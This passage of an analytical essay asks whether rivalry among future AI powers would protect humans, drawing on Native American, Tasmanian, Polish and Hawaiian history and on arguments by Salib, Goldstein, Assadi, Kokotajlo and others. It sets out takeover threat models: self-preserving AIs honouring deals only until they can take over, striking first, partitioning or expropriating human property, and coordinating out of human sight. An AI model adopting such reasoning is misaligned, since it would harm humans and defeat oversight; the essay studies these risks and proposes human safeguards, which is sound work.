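Humans can lose their weight among AI powers without being attacked if AI economies grow much faster than theirs. *The Balance of Power*, by Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, calls a system resource stable when the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies do better than others, so resource stability would do little to protect humans from this. Between two AI powers, humans can tip the balance only if their resources exceed the gap between the two. Suppose one AI power grows from 45 to 450, the other grows from 45 to 430, and humans stay at 10. Human support no longer matters, because the weaker AI power and humans together have only 440. This happens even though humans still have everything they started with and the AI powers are within 5 percent of each other.

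Mohseni's model of a single growing AI suggests that trade and resistance may lose their value in the same way. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a mutually beneficial deal with a self-preserving AI would probably last only until the AI could take over. They think such deals work between humans because neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and they doubt this would hold with a sufficiently intelligent and autonomous AI.

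Goldstein explains why humans may not be able to rely on a bargain they make with AI powers early, while humans are still strong. A growing AI will be able to demand new terms once it is stronger, and humans can foresee this. They may therefore prefer to fight while they still have a chance, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The AI can foresee that too, and may attack first.

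An example with one AI shows how hard it can be to persuade the declining side not to fight. Suppose the two sides share 100 units a year. War would permanently reduce that to 80, all of which would go to the winner. Humans have an even chance of winning today, so war now is worth 40 a year to them. After a year of AI progress, their chance will fall to one in ten. War will then be worth 8 a year to humans and 72 to the AI, so any later bargain will leave humans with between 8 and 28. Over the first year and the ten that follow, fighting now is worth 11 × 40 = 440 to humans. Peace is worth at most 100 + 10 × 28 = 380, even if the AI gives up everything in the first year. The AI therefore can't offer humans enough today to make up for what it will be able to take later.

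People who know that defeat could mean extinction might accept far less than these averages suggest. That makes a deliberate human attack less likely, but it doesn't make the AI's promise more binding. Salib admitted in the interview that his argument has the same weakness. If both sides can see a date in the near future when trade will stop being worthwhile, they can expect a fight on that date, and each has a reason to start it sooner. When Filan asked how worried people should be about this, Salib said "medium worried". He added that the end of human usefulness must at least not be obvious to either side. That condition is fragile because one side may be much better at forecasting than the other.

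Salib and Goldstein suggest ways for humans to keep their weight longer. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight. Humans could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI seized power, which would hurt AIs much more than people. If there were several AI powers, this system would also harm those that had not attacked, giving them a reason to restrain any that might. But it would also give all of them a reason to cooperate in disabling it.

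The limit on self-improvement is hard to agree on because, as Goldstein points out, even limited self-improvement makes the AI stronger in the next round of bargaining. Rival AI powers could help enforce a limit, since each wants to stop the others from getting ahead. But if they all grow tenfold together, the balance among them is unchanged and none has a reason to object, even though humans have lost most of their weight.

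The small-state analogy therefore predicts that AI powers will leave humans alone as long as human labour, resistance or support makes a real difference to them. That period could be long if AIs stay short of something that humans do not compete for, or if two closely matched powers both need human help. When it ends, the typical failure is partition, which would probably begin as a settlement between AI powers that wanted to avoid fighting each other. As in Poland, the first partition might take only part of what humans had.

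## Test two: would AI powers treat human rights as binding?

In an online discussion in about 2019, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a prophet in a Native American nation who noticed that European states kept a rough peace with one another. The prophet advised the nation to register as a state, sign treaties, make alliances and rely on the same balance of power. Kokotajlo thought this advice would have been disastrous. European states were constantly at war, yet they still divided up much of the world among themselves and often left their native allies out of the deal. He expected rival AIs to treat humans in a similar way.

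Kokotajlo modelled the prophet on the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued in 2009 that people living among far more capable robots would be like retirees choosing a country to move to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the locals to obey the law. On this view, humans could live well on what they own if the robots apply the same law to humans as to each other. Historical cases cannot show which of the two is right. Even Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, calls a related set of conquests suggestive but says they prove nothing about AI.

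The disagreement is about standing, or whether the powers would treat their rules as applying to humans. We can test a claim that they would by asking which AI power would still lose something by taking humans' property if humans had nothing to sell and could not fight back. In the model of two powers dividing a prize of 100, trade (*t*) and resistance (*r*) would then be zero, so the loss from setting a precedent (*s*) would have to reach 50 alone.

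### Why robbing humans might not look like theft

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a reason to think *s* would be close to zero. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they picture two AIs that agree to leave each other's things alone unless both gain from a trade. The agreement benefits both AIs without requiring either to accept that humans own most of the Earth. One AI also wouldn't refuse to deal with another for robbing humans, just as you don't conclude that a man is a thief when you see him take eggs from a hen in his barn.

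Taking a hen's eggs is no evidence that someone would rob people, because honest people take eggs too. Suppose one AI power in ten would rob other AIs, and all of those would also take things from humans. If half of the honest powers also take things from humans, catching a power doing so raises the chance that it would rob other AIs from 10 percent to only 18 percent. If just 5 percent of the honest powers do, the chance rises to 69 percent. Robbing humans would therefore badly damage an AI's reputation where AIs usually respect human property, but do little damage where they usually don't. Either habit could sustain itself, so much depends on which one AIs start with.

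Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would need to judge each other by past conduct. The AIs might instead inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. Humans couldn't take part in such deals because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. If AI powers can check each other directly, the others learn nothing new about an AI when it robs humans.

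Yudkowsky and Soares also compare human ownership of the future to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let the mice make every big decision by running across a board. They would expect people to take over, but would not try to guess the date. The comparison leaves out a possibility Hanson relies on, that the people in the city might own their houses under the same laws that give the mice theirs.

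### How European powers settled claims to other people's land

European powers once made an agreement much like the one between the two AIs, and an American court case shows how it worked. In 1773 and 1775, private buyers bought land from chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations. William M'Intosh bought the same land from the United States government in 1818, and the heirs of one of the earlier buyers sued him in a case to which neither nation was a party. The University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh* recounts that the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for M'Intosh because private citizens could not buy land from Native Americans.

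In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall traced the rule to the European powers' competition for American land. To avoid going to war over it, they needed a principle to regulate their claims against one another, and they settled on discovery. The government whose subjects discovered a country had a title to it that was good against every other European government. Only that government could then acquire the land from the people living there, and in its relations with those people, "no other power could interpose between them."

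This is the partition from the model, written as law. It reduced the risk of war between the powers, and it also removed the outside help that the inhabitants might have had. The powers still fought over which of them had discovered what. France and Britain both claimed the Ohio valley, for example, and went to war. But neither doubted that the winner would have title to land where other people lived. In the peace of 1763 Britain gave up its claims west of the Mississippi, where it did not hold a foot of ground. What it surrendered, Marshall explained, was the right to acquire that land, and France would have treated any later British purchase from the inhabitants as an invasion. (European governments agreed on similar rules for Africa at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85.)

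The inhabitants kept a right to live on their land, and sometimes the powers protected it. In 1763 the British crown reserved a large area in the west for them and forbade its subjects to settle or buy land there. According to Marshall, Britain did this because the Native nations were "too powerful and brave not to be dreaded as formidable enemies". On this account, the protection depended on their power and could be expected to last about as long as Britain feared them.

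Marshall also described a rule that should have protected Native Americans even without weight. He wrote that conquerors normally left the property of the conquered alone because public opinion demanded it, and a ruler who ignored public opinion put his own power at risk. Hanson hopes for something similar. But Marshall declared that the rule could not apply to Native Americans, whom he called savages, impossible either to mix with or to govern. That description was racist and plainly false of the Cherokee of his own day, but it still served to justify an exception. AI powers could easily find grounds for a similar exception, since humans really would be slow and unable to follow many of their contracts.

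His last argument is the most worrying for Hanson's side. He said that once people had settled a country under the discovery rule, and "the property of the great mass of the community originates in it", no court could question the rule. Recognising Native ownership would have cast doubt on almost every settler's title. The general desire for secure property therefore protected the settlers, even though one might expect it to protect the original owners.

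### What the Cherokee gained by winning in court

By 1828 the Cherokee had a written constitution, courts, a newspaper and many farms much like their neighbours'. Georgia nevertheless extended its own laws over their land. The Cherokee sued in the Supreme Court, which can hear cases that foreign states bring against a US state.

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice Marshall held that the Cherokee could not sue in the U.S. Supreme Court because they were not a foreign state. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to that of a ward to a guardian. Doctrine of Discovery's *The Marshall Trilogy* points out that a majority of the judges accepted that the Cherokee were a distinct political society capable of governing itself, so the ruling was not a judgement about their abilities. The reasoning rested partly on how other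 powers saw the tribes. The Court observed that foreign nations would regard any attempt to buy the tribes' land or form a political connection with them as an invasion of American territory, which left the Cherokee with no other power to turn to.

A year later, the Cherokee won in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832). Georgia had sentenced the Vermont missionary Samuel Worcester to four years' hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. As an American citizen, he could bring the case that the Cherokee could not. Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the following January and gave away Cherokee land by lottery. President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokee gone, did nothing to stop it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the homeland. The nation's elected government rejected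 the treaty, but the US Senate ratified it by a single vote, and in 1838 soldiers forced out about 16,000 people. Thousands died; the usual estimate is 4,000.

A right can be valid in law and still bind nobody. The Court recognised the Cherokee's rights, but the only power able to enforce the ruling stood to gain from ignoring it. A law that gave humans rights against AI powers would have the same weakness unless some AI power stood to lose when it was broken. Some Cherokee in North Carolina stayed, partly because they already lived outside the nation's borders and partly because a white merchant, William Holland Thomas, bought land for them in his own name. The courts recognised him as an owner, so his title protected them better than a treaty did.

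### How the Haudenosaunee used two empires

Rivalry did help some unrecognised peoples for a long time. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois Confederacy, lived in what is now New York State, between the French in Canada and the English on the coast. In 1701 they made peace with France and its native allies at Montreal and promised to stay neutral in future wars between the two empires. That summer they also renewed their alliance with the English at Albany. For roughly the next fifty years, each empire had to worry that mistreating the Haudenosaunee would drive them to the other side. They received gifts and good terms of trade, and kept most of their land while nations nearer the coast lost theirs. They had perhaps 2,000 fighting men, so their position was much like that of humans with 10 units of resources between two AI powers with 45 each.

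This arrangement ended when France lost Canada in 1760. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, soon cut back the gifts, and in 1763 many Senecas, the westernmost of the Haudenosaunee nations, joined a wider war against the British. The American Revolution created a new rivalry, but this time the confederacy split. Most Oneidas and Tuscaroras sided with the Americans, and most of the others sided with the British. American troops burned about forty Haudenosaunee towns in 1779. In the peace treaty of 1783, Britain handed its claims to the United States without mentioning its native allies, and it failed them again after 1814.

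The Haudenosaunee gained favourable terms once more in 1794. The United States was fighting other Native nations in Ohio and feared that the Haudenosaunee would join them, so it signed a treaty that recognised Haudenosaunee lands and returned some territory to the Senecas. The fighting was almost over by then. The treaty is still in force, but once the fighting ended, New York State and private land companies acquired most of the land the Haudenosaunee had left.

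The empires treated the Haudenosaunee well for half a century, but the Haudenosaunee had no lasting rights once the empires stopped needing them. Still, humans who had fifty years between two AI powers might use the time to get something more durable than gifts.

### Assadi's reply: AIs that own things will protect owners

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, thinks property rights could be durable. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026) proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages and own things. Filan questioned Assadi about the idea at length in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (February 2026). Unlike Salib and Goldstein's proposal, Assadi's does not depend on AIs wanting human labour. Humans could live on income from their land and shares even if they did no useful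 work.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not seize everything in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars. They have enough votes to change the constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi argues that they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing, so the robber would have less to buy, even if nobody could rob them in turn. If AIs own property under the same laws as humans, they should reason the same way about robbing humans.

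In the model, *s* could therefore be large when *t* and *r* are zero. The argument gets stronger as AIs get richer. Suppose an AI power owns 1,000 and would gain 50 from its half of what humans hold. If joining in the partition raises its own chance of losing everything later by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 50, which cancels the gain. If it owns 10,000, an increase of half a percentage point is enough. Human labour and resistance will probably matter less as AIs advance, so a protection that grows with AI wealth would be very valuable. This protection depends on whether robbing humans would put the robber at any greater risk.

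Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. In the interview, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. A civil war caused part of this. More importantly, the Bolsheviks attacked property in general, so hardly any owner in Russia could feel safe. War Communism therefore doesn't show what would happen if AI powers robbed only humans, who are one clearly marked group.

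Past seizures of one group's property have had mixed effects on other owners. When Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asian minority in 1972 and gave away its businesses, the economy shrank badly. But the expelled owners had run much of the country's trade, so Uganda lost their work as well as other people's confidence. Humans who lived on rents would have no work to withdraw. In the 1930s the Nazi government robbed German Jews, who had owned property under the same laws as their neighbours, and most other German owners went on investing. Assadi builds on this case. The pastor Martin Niemöller supported Hitler at first and turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The persecution did spread, as Assadi says, but Niemöller saw the danger late and many others never saw it. Assadi attributes the Holocaust to an irrational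 ideology that AIs need not share. That may be right about the robbers, but the argument depends on bystanders becoming alarmed, and most of them didn't.

### How much conquerors took

Assadi also thinks that people exaggerate how often conquest led to total expropriation. Spain made members of the Aztec royal family into nobles. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands and titles under the British and lost them only in 1948. The Mongols considered killing the people of northern China and turning the country into pasture, but decided to tax them instead. Assadi argues that Jackson's treatment of the Cherokee was a blunder even in selfish terms, because tribes further west learned that American promises were worthless and fought harder.

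These cases are evidence that a stronger group doesn't always take everything, but they are less reassuring about how much it leaves. The Aztec nobles and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their property because the conquerors found them useful for governing everyone else, and the Mongols spared people who could pay taxes. Humans with no useful work to do would be in a worse position than any of these groups.

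Assadi contrasts Jackson's policy with Thomas Jefferson's. Jefferson wanted the Cherokee to take up modern farming, after which they would need much less land and the United States could acquire the rest. In the interview, Assadi estimates that they would have needed perhaps 10 percent of their land, describes the purchase of the rest as "semi-coerced", and calls the policy economically rational, though not just. An AI power that treated humans this way might take nine-tenths of what they own. Assadi accepts that wars and partial seizures will continue, and argues against extinction and total expropriation. The two sides therefore disagree less about partition than they seem to.

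Jackson's blunder is not much comfort either, because the settlers who got Cherokee land bore very little of the burden of later wars in the west. Assadi suggested that AIs would police one another, as the United States should have policed those settlers. Filan answered that the United States would have had a hard time policing Jackson.

### Would weaker AIs fear being next?

Assadi expects many kinds of AI with different abilities. If the stronger ones rob humans, the weakest will see that they are now at the bottom. Filan objected that the stronger AIs have an obvious place to stop, because the weakest AIs still do useful work and humans do none. The stronger AIs can therefore exclude those who do no useful work without threatening the rest.

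Assadi answered that the A systems will not be useful forever. Better AIs will replace them too, and they will then own property and do no work, as humans do. A rule that lets others rob whoever stops working would hurt anyone who expects to stop. This is the best part of the case, because it gives nearly every AI a selfish reason to protect idle owners. But it assumes that AIs expect to retire. An AI that can upgrade itself, or that cares only about a goal and is happy to leave everything to a better successor, does not need to provide for retirement. Assadi replies that if AIs can keep upgrading, perhaps humans can as well. Filan thinks that would be harder, since engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade and nobody designed the human brain.

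Some AIs might never become obsolete. Filan imagined a case where such AIs do 60 percent of all work, weaker AIs do the other 40 percent, and humans do nothing. Assadi thinks that robbing humans could still be a mistake, because the weaker AIs might strike or ask for higher wages. Filan pointed out that the stronger AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, which no human conqueror could do with captured land. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own computers first. They agreed that nobody knows how hard it will be to protect computers from such sabotage.

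Suppose Assadi is right about the strike. The weaker AIs still have to see an attack on humans as a threat to themselves, and the stronger ones have every reason to persuade them otherwise. They could offer a binding guarantee that covers AIs and nobody else. Here the argument comes back to whether AIs can verify each other's promises. Assadi doubts that they will do it perfectly, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and an AI that several parties built to enforce a treaty might contain a hidden back door. Weaker AIs might also be unable to inspect it properly. The worse AIs are at checking one another, the more they have to go by past behaviour, and the safer humans are. (Experiments on whether present AI systems favour other AIs over people are relevant to where they might draw the line.)

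### The treatment of animals

People do not let animals into their property system, and Filan asked why AIs would let humans into theirs. Assadi, drawing on the researcher Katja Grace, answered that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them, even though they could do useful work such as cleaning the insides of pipes. AIs, by contrast, will be able to talk to us. Filan replied that AIs may cooperate in ways that humans cannot follow, just as ants cannot follow a contract.

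Assadi compared this to Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man might never understand Amazon's corporate structure, but Amazon does not rob him, because both started out in the same system of property. That is true, but both are also subject to a stronger government with police to enforce its laws, and so are Alaska and the other 49 states. The AI powers would have no such government above them, just as the European empires in America had none.

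Filan then raised the case of pigs, which cannot grasp property but in some sense do not want to die, and which we kill anyway. If the fear of setting a bad example restrained the strong, people who expect smarter AIs should already have stopped eating meat. Assadi replied that animals do not respect one another's lives, so there is no shared rule to break, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. But Filan's impression was that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk. Assadi, a former vegetarian, said the argument might be a reason to become one again.

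Most of the people who understood the argument best were not acting on it. What one person eats will not influence any future AI, so changing their diet to set an example would be a sacrifice with no effect. A major AI power's conduct could have more influence, because the other powers would notice it. The treatment of animals shows how easily the strong can leave a whole class of beings out of their rules, but it is weaker evidence about how a handful of powers would behave when they are all watching each other.

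### What happened in Tasmania

Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. In Assadi's account, the Tasmanians had been cut off for about 12,000 years and had lost most of their technology. They had no authorities to negotiate with, the Europeans slaughtered them in a brief war, and the survivors died out in a penal colony. (The survivors were sent to Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast, which Assadi tentatively calls Baffin Island in the interview. It was a place of exile, not a prison for convicts.) Assadi thinks AI will be different because the gap in ability will start out narrower and humans and AIs will begin inside one property system.

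Some of this is wrong in ways that affect the argument. Britain settled Tasmania in 1803 partly to keep France from claiming it, so rivalry between two powers helped bring the colonists there. The war of the 1820s was more than scattered clashes. Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828, and in 1830 he sent more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a line to drive Aboriginal people out of the settled districts. Aboriginal fighters killed about 200 colonists.

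The Tasmanians also had leaders who negotiated. From 1830 the government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled the island with Aboriginal guides and made terms with one group after another. At the end of 1831 two leaders, Tongerlongeter and Montpelliatta, agreed to stop fighting, and the government moved their people to Flinders Island. Most of those exiled there died, largely of respiratory diseases. In 1846 eight survivors petitioned Queen Victoria. They wrote that they were not prisoners, and that they had given up their country under an agreement with Governor Arthur and kept their side of it. The historian Henry Reynolds has argued that this agreement was in effect a treaty.

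The Tasmanians did not die out either. Aboriginal families descend from women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands, many of whom the sealers had abducted, and from others such as Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island and died in 1905. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. Aboriginal organisations and others dispute who belongs to the community, but not that it exists. The community has won back some land and is reviving a language, palawa kani, from written and recorded fragments.

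Assadi's first explanation, that the gap in ability made bargaining impossible, is therefore wrong. The Tasmanians bargained, and they lost their country because Britain did not have to keep its word. Most of Assadi's case now depends on the claim about a shared property system.

### Is it enough to start inside one system?

The claim has some merit. Unlike colonists, who came from outside, AIs are built by people and start work in an economy where humans own nearly everything. If AIs later buy land and data centres from people, their titles will trace back to human sellers. An AI that declared human ownership void would then cast doubt on its own purchases. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the side that had bought land from Native nations had a reason to defend Native ownership. It lost, and Marshall could dismiss its claim because most property in the country came from the crown. Humans would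 therefore want most AI property to come from human sellers. Even then, AIs might agree to honour all past purchases and ignore human ownership from that day on.

Kokotajlo answered a similar point from Hanson with another story. The people of Atlantis hire European workers and craftsmen from 1500 on, but forbid themselves to learn European techniques. By 1800, Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge, even though the Europeans arrived as their employees and under their laws.

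Hawaii came fairly close to this. Britain, France and the United States all recognised the Hawaiian kingdom in the 1840s. The kingdom adopted private ownership of land and from 1850 let foreigners buy it. Foreign planters came to dominate the sugar industry, and in 1893 a group made up mostly of American and European residents overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani while American marines stood by. When the United States annexed the islands in 1898, the shared property system protected individual owners much better than it protected what Hawaiians held in common. Private owners generally kept their titles, as Assadi would expect, but the United States took about 1.8 million acres of crown and government land without compensation, and Hawaiians lost their state.

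Such a system also has to hold whenever an AI is tempted to break it. Filan supposed that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of robbing humans, and that once one does, the others have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one robs humans is about 10 percent with 20 AIs and 39 percent with 100. Having more AIs also means that more of them could enforce the rules, but they have to act immediately. If the first robber keeps what it took, robbing humans becomes normal, and other AIs stop treating it as a sign of bad character. Assadi admitted that this was somewhat concerning.

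Assadi puts the risk of something like extinction or human slavery at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are guesses, and they assume that AIs join the economy gradually. Assadi agrees that one AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, could rob humans without hurting itself if it quickly outgrew everyone else.

If humans are like an unrecognised people, AI powers will probably have many rules about human land, factories and computers, but those rules will mostly settle which AI power gets them. Breaking a rule will then count as a wrong against another AI power, not against humans. Humans can avoid this if they gain standing while AIs still depend on them, if later generations of AI still hold their own property under the same titles and courts as humans, and if the first AI power to rob humans loses more than it takes.

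## Test three: would each AI power rule over people of its own?

Humans might also become subjects, with each AI power governing the people in its own territory or its own part of the economy. This could happen through a partition, or through governments and companies slowly handing the running of a country to AI systems. To test whether a balance would protect such people, suppose one AI power starts to mistreat its own humans. Someone who relies on the balance should be able to say what another AI power would lose by letting this happen, or what the humans could withhold.

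A ruler that starves or imprisons its own people usually does other rulers very little harm, because it does not threaten their independence. In the Peace of Augsburg (1555), the Catholic and Lutheran princes of Germany made peace partly by agreeing that each prince could choose between the two faiths for his own territory. This made the princes safer from one another, but subjects who disagreed with their prince's choice had to conform or leave.

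Concern for the balance of power can even work against a government's subjects. Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge government killed at least 1.5 million Cambodians through execution, overwork and hunger. Vietnam overthrew it, mainly because Khmer Rouge troops kept attacking across the border. China then invaded Vietnam in retaliation, and China and the United States supported letting the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations because they wanted to contain Vietnam and its Soviet ally. Vietnam thus suffered the punishment that rivals inflict on an attacker (*d* in the model), even though its invasion had ended the killing.

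### Checks among rulers and checks that subjects hold

People who expect many AIs to restrain one another often appeal to the US Constitution. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, praises the Constitution for setting institutions against each other and proposes a similar framework for AIs with many different goals. Each AI would be a small player among many, so it would have an interest in maintaining the rules that let it deal with the rest.

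Peter McCluskey responded to the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in July 2022. He also discussed Yudkowsky's worry that AIs might deal with one another through voluntary agreements and mutual checks, but still act towards humans as "an unchecked government that has little need for humans". He expected the truth to lie somewhere between this worry and Foresight's hopes, and could not tell which was closer. But he concluded that checks among AIs would at best leave humans in a precarious position.

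Like Yudkowsky and Soares, McCluskey expects AIs to cooperate better with one another than with people. McCluskey compares humans to cats, which are very good at getting people to feed them but have no way to join in when people talk to each other and to vets about spaying them. Similarly, "Chimpanzees are not helped much by a better balance of power among humans."

The American example also depends on voters' control over government, which AIs could not provide for one another. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), the classic defence of divided government, James Madison called dependence on the people the "primary controul" on government. The people chose the legislature and, less directly, the president. Madison wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," but he counted the rivalry between officials among the "auxiliary precautions". Without elections, Congress and the president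 might still check each other, but they would be protecting their own shares of power.

Another of Madison's arguments looks more useful for AI. He argued that minorities are safer in a large republic than in a small one, because a large one contains so many interests and religious sects that a majority can seldom unite behind an unjust plan. This works for a minority whose support the others may need. But in 1790 the United States had nearly 700,000 enslaved people, about 18 percent of its population, and the rivalries between farmers and merchants, or Baptists and Anglicans, did little for them because no party needed their votes. The Constitution even gave the southern states extra seats in Congress for the people they enslaved.

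*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) comes closer to what Madison had in mind. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and businesses, and proposes that each of the four check the others, so the people would do some of the checking themselves. However, the proposal relies on the institutions of present liberal democracies, so it needs to explain why AI systems and the people who direct them would keep obeying those institutions.

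### How free governments treat the people they rule

David Hume noticed in the 1740s that rulers who check one another can still treat everyone else harshly. He wrote in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary* that free governments make their own citizens happy but are "the most ruinous and oppressive to their provinces". A king who conquers a province soon sees his old and new subjects in much the same way, since he rules both. In a republic, the conquerors make the laws, and they set taxes and trade restrictions to profit from the conquered.

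Hume's best example is Cicero's complaint that the provinces would be better off without the Roman republic's laws against extortion by governors. A governor who feared prosecution had to steal enough to bribe his judges as well as enrich himself. The same could happen if AI powers inspected one another's treatment of humans and the inspectors accepted a share of what was taken from them.

Adam Smith similarly argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that slaves were better off under an arbitrary government than a free one. Where slave owners sit in the assembly or elect it, he reasoned, no magistrate dares to interfere with how an owner treats his slaves, but an emperor can. Smith's example was Vedius Pollio, a rich Roman who ordered a slave cut up and thrown into his fish pond for a small offence. The emperor Augustus made him free that slave and all his others. In a lecture that Liberty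 Fund (2019) quotes, Smith said that the lawmakers in a slave-owning free country "are persons who have slaves themselves" and would never pass laws to ease the slaves' treatment.

Garrett (2025), in *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets*, describes several reasons Smith gave for the survival of slavery. One was that masters were too proud to bargain with people they looked down on and preferred to give them orders. Another was that slaves made up much of their owners' wealth, which bought political influence. Smith inferred that the Quakers of Pennsylvania could agree to free their slaves only because they owned so few. AI powers might have no such pride. But if each had a large stake in the humans it ruled, they could still unite against any authority that tried to limit how each treated its humans.

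The historical record supports only part of this. Smith thought that slaves fared better in the French colonies, where royal officials could restrain the owners. But in 1788 Nicolas Lejeune, a planter in French Saint-Domingue, tortured two enslaved women so badly that they died. Fourteen people he enslaved reported him, and royal officials tried to have him punished, but other planters rallied to his defence and the officials failed. The crown had the legal authority to protect slaves but depended too much on their owners to use it. The Congo fits Hume's view even less well. Leopold II of Belgium ruled it as an absolute monarch from 1885 and used killing and hostage-taking to force its people to collect rubber. The worst abuses declined only after an international campaign and the transfer of the colony to Belgium's elected government in 1908.

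Elected lawmakers also abolished slavery, which Smith had thought nearly impossible. Britain's Parliament ended it in most of the empire in the 1830s over the objections of colonial assemblies full of planters. Slave owners had influence in Parliament but did not control it. Smith's general rule about free and arbitrary governments therefore holds up less well than his mechanism, in which subjects can get help from an authority that is above their masters and does not depend on the masters. AI powers in a balance would have no such authority above them.

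### The serfs of Poland-Lithuania

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth gave its nobles unusually strong protection from their king and from each other. They elected him, and after 1505 he could not make major new laws without parliament's consent. From 1652 a single deputy could end one of its sessions by objecting. The nobles were less than a tenth of the population. Most of the rest were peasants, and the law tied many of them to a landlord's estate. In 1518 the king stopped hearing complaints from peasants on nobles' land. A law of 1520 required at least one day of unpaid work a week, and by the eighteenth century many households owed three days or more. Landlords could sentence serfs to death until 1768.

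Hume wrote that each Polish noble had his own vassals, while the Venetian nobles governed everyone jointly and none had any authority except through the whole body. He expected Venetian rule to be milder, because cruelty that enriches one noble does nothing for the others. If he was right, humans would do better under AI powers that governed them jointly than under AI powers that each had people of their own. But McCluskey feared joint government. It might well stop an individual AI from abusing people, but if all the AIs gained from a policy that harmed humans, nobody outside the arrangement could object.

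Historians partly support the idea that the nobles' freedom made serfdom worse. In a 1957 article on eastern Europe, Jerome Blum listed the nobles' growing political power among the main causes of serfdom, along with the decline of towns and the spread of farming for the market. But serfdom became at least as harsh in Russia, where no parliament of nobles restrained the tsar and landlords could sell serfs apart from the land. Conditions in the Commonwealth also varied. Peasants on crown estates could take complaints to a royal court, and peasants everywhere ran away.

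The partitions of Poland provide a better comparison, since the same kinds of peasants came under different rulers. Austria took Galicia in 1772. In the 1780s its emperor, Joseph II, gave Galician peasants more freedom to marry and move, and limited their unpaid work to three days a week. He wanted peasants who could pay taxes and serve in his army. Russia gave the serfs in its share no similar relief. The partitions were a disaster by the standards of the balance of power, but they brought some serfs legal protection. When Polish nobles planned a rising against Austria in 1846, Galician peasants attacked the manors and killed about a thousand people.

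### What has made rulers treat their subjects well

Joseph's motives were common. Rulers have usually needed their subjects' work, taxes and military service, and have made concessions to get them. In 1794 Tadeusz Kościuszko, who led the Polish uprising against Russia, needed peasants to fight for him, so he promised them personal freedom and reduced the work they owed. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a much older example. Bronze was scarce, so ancient rulers could equip only a small elite, who fought from chariots and dominated everyone else. Once rulers had iron weapons, they could arm a large part of the population, and economic inequality fell.

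Subjects can also revolt. "Force is always on the side of the governed", Hume wrote, because the governed far outnumber their rulers. Government therefore rests on opinion. Even a tyrant who drives his subjects like animals has to persuade his guards that they should obey him.

Finally, subjects can leave. In 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France and forbade ordinary Protestants to emigrate, but more than 150,000 escaped. The ruler of Brandenburg, whose territory had lost much of its population in the Thirty Years' War, offered them land and tax exemptions, and about 20,000 went there.

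Rivalry between rulers strengthened some of these protections. A king who feared his neighbours had more reason to want prosperous farmers and willing soldiers. This worked even if the neighbours didn't care about his subjects, but only because he needed those subjects to compete. If AIs become better workers and soldiers than people, the same rivalry will push rulers to replace people with AIs.

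| What protects subjects | What it depends on | If AIs do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Work and taxes | Rulers earn more when people are productive | Mostly disappears |
| Soldiers and officials | Rulers need people to carry out orders | Disappears once machines guard and administer the state |
| Revolt | People can organise and do damage | Lasts until surveillance and autonomous weapons can prevent it |
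| Leaving | Another ruler wants the people who leave | Lasts only if some ruler still wants people |

Comparative advantage might keep some humans employed, but if their wages were very low, a ruler could collect little tax from them and would lose little by neglecting them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI replaces that work, the paper argues, the second reason disappears and the first weakens, because people have less money and leverage.

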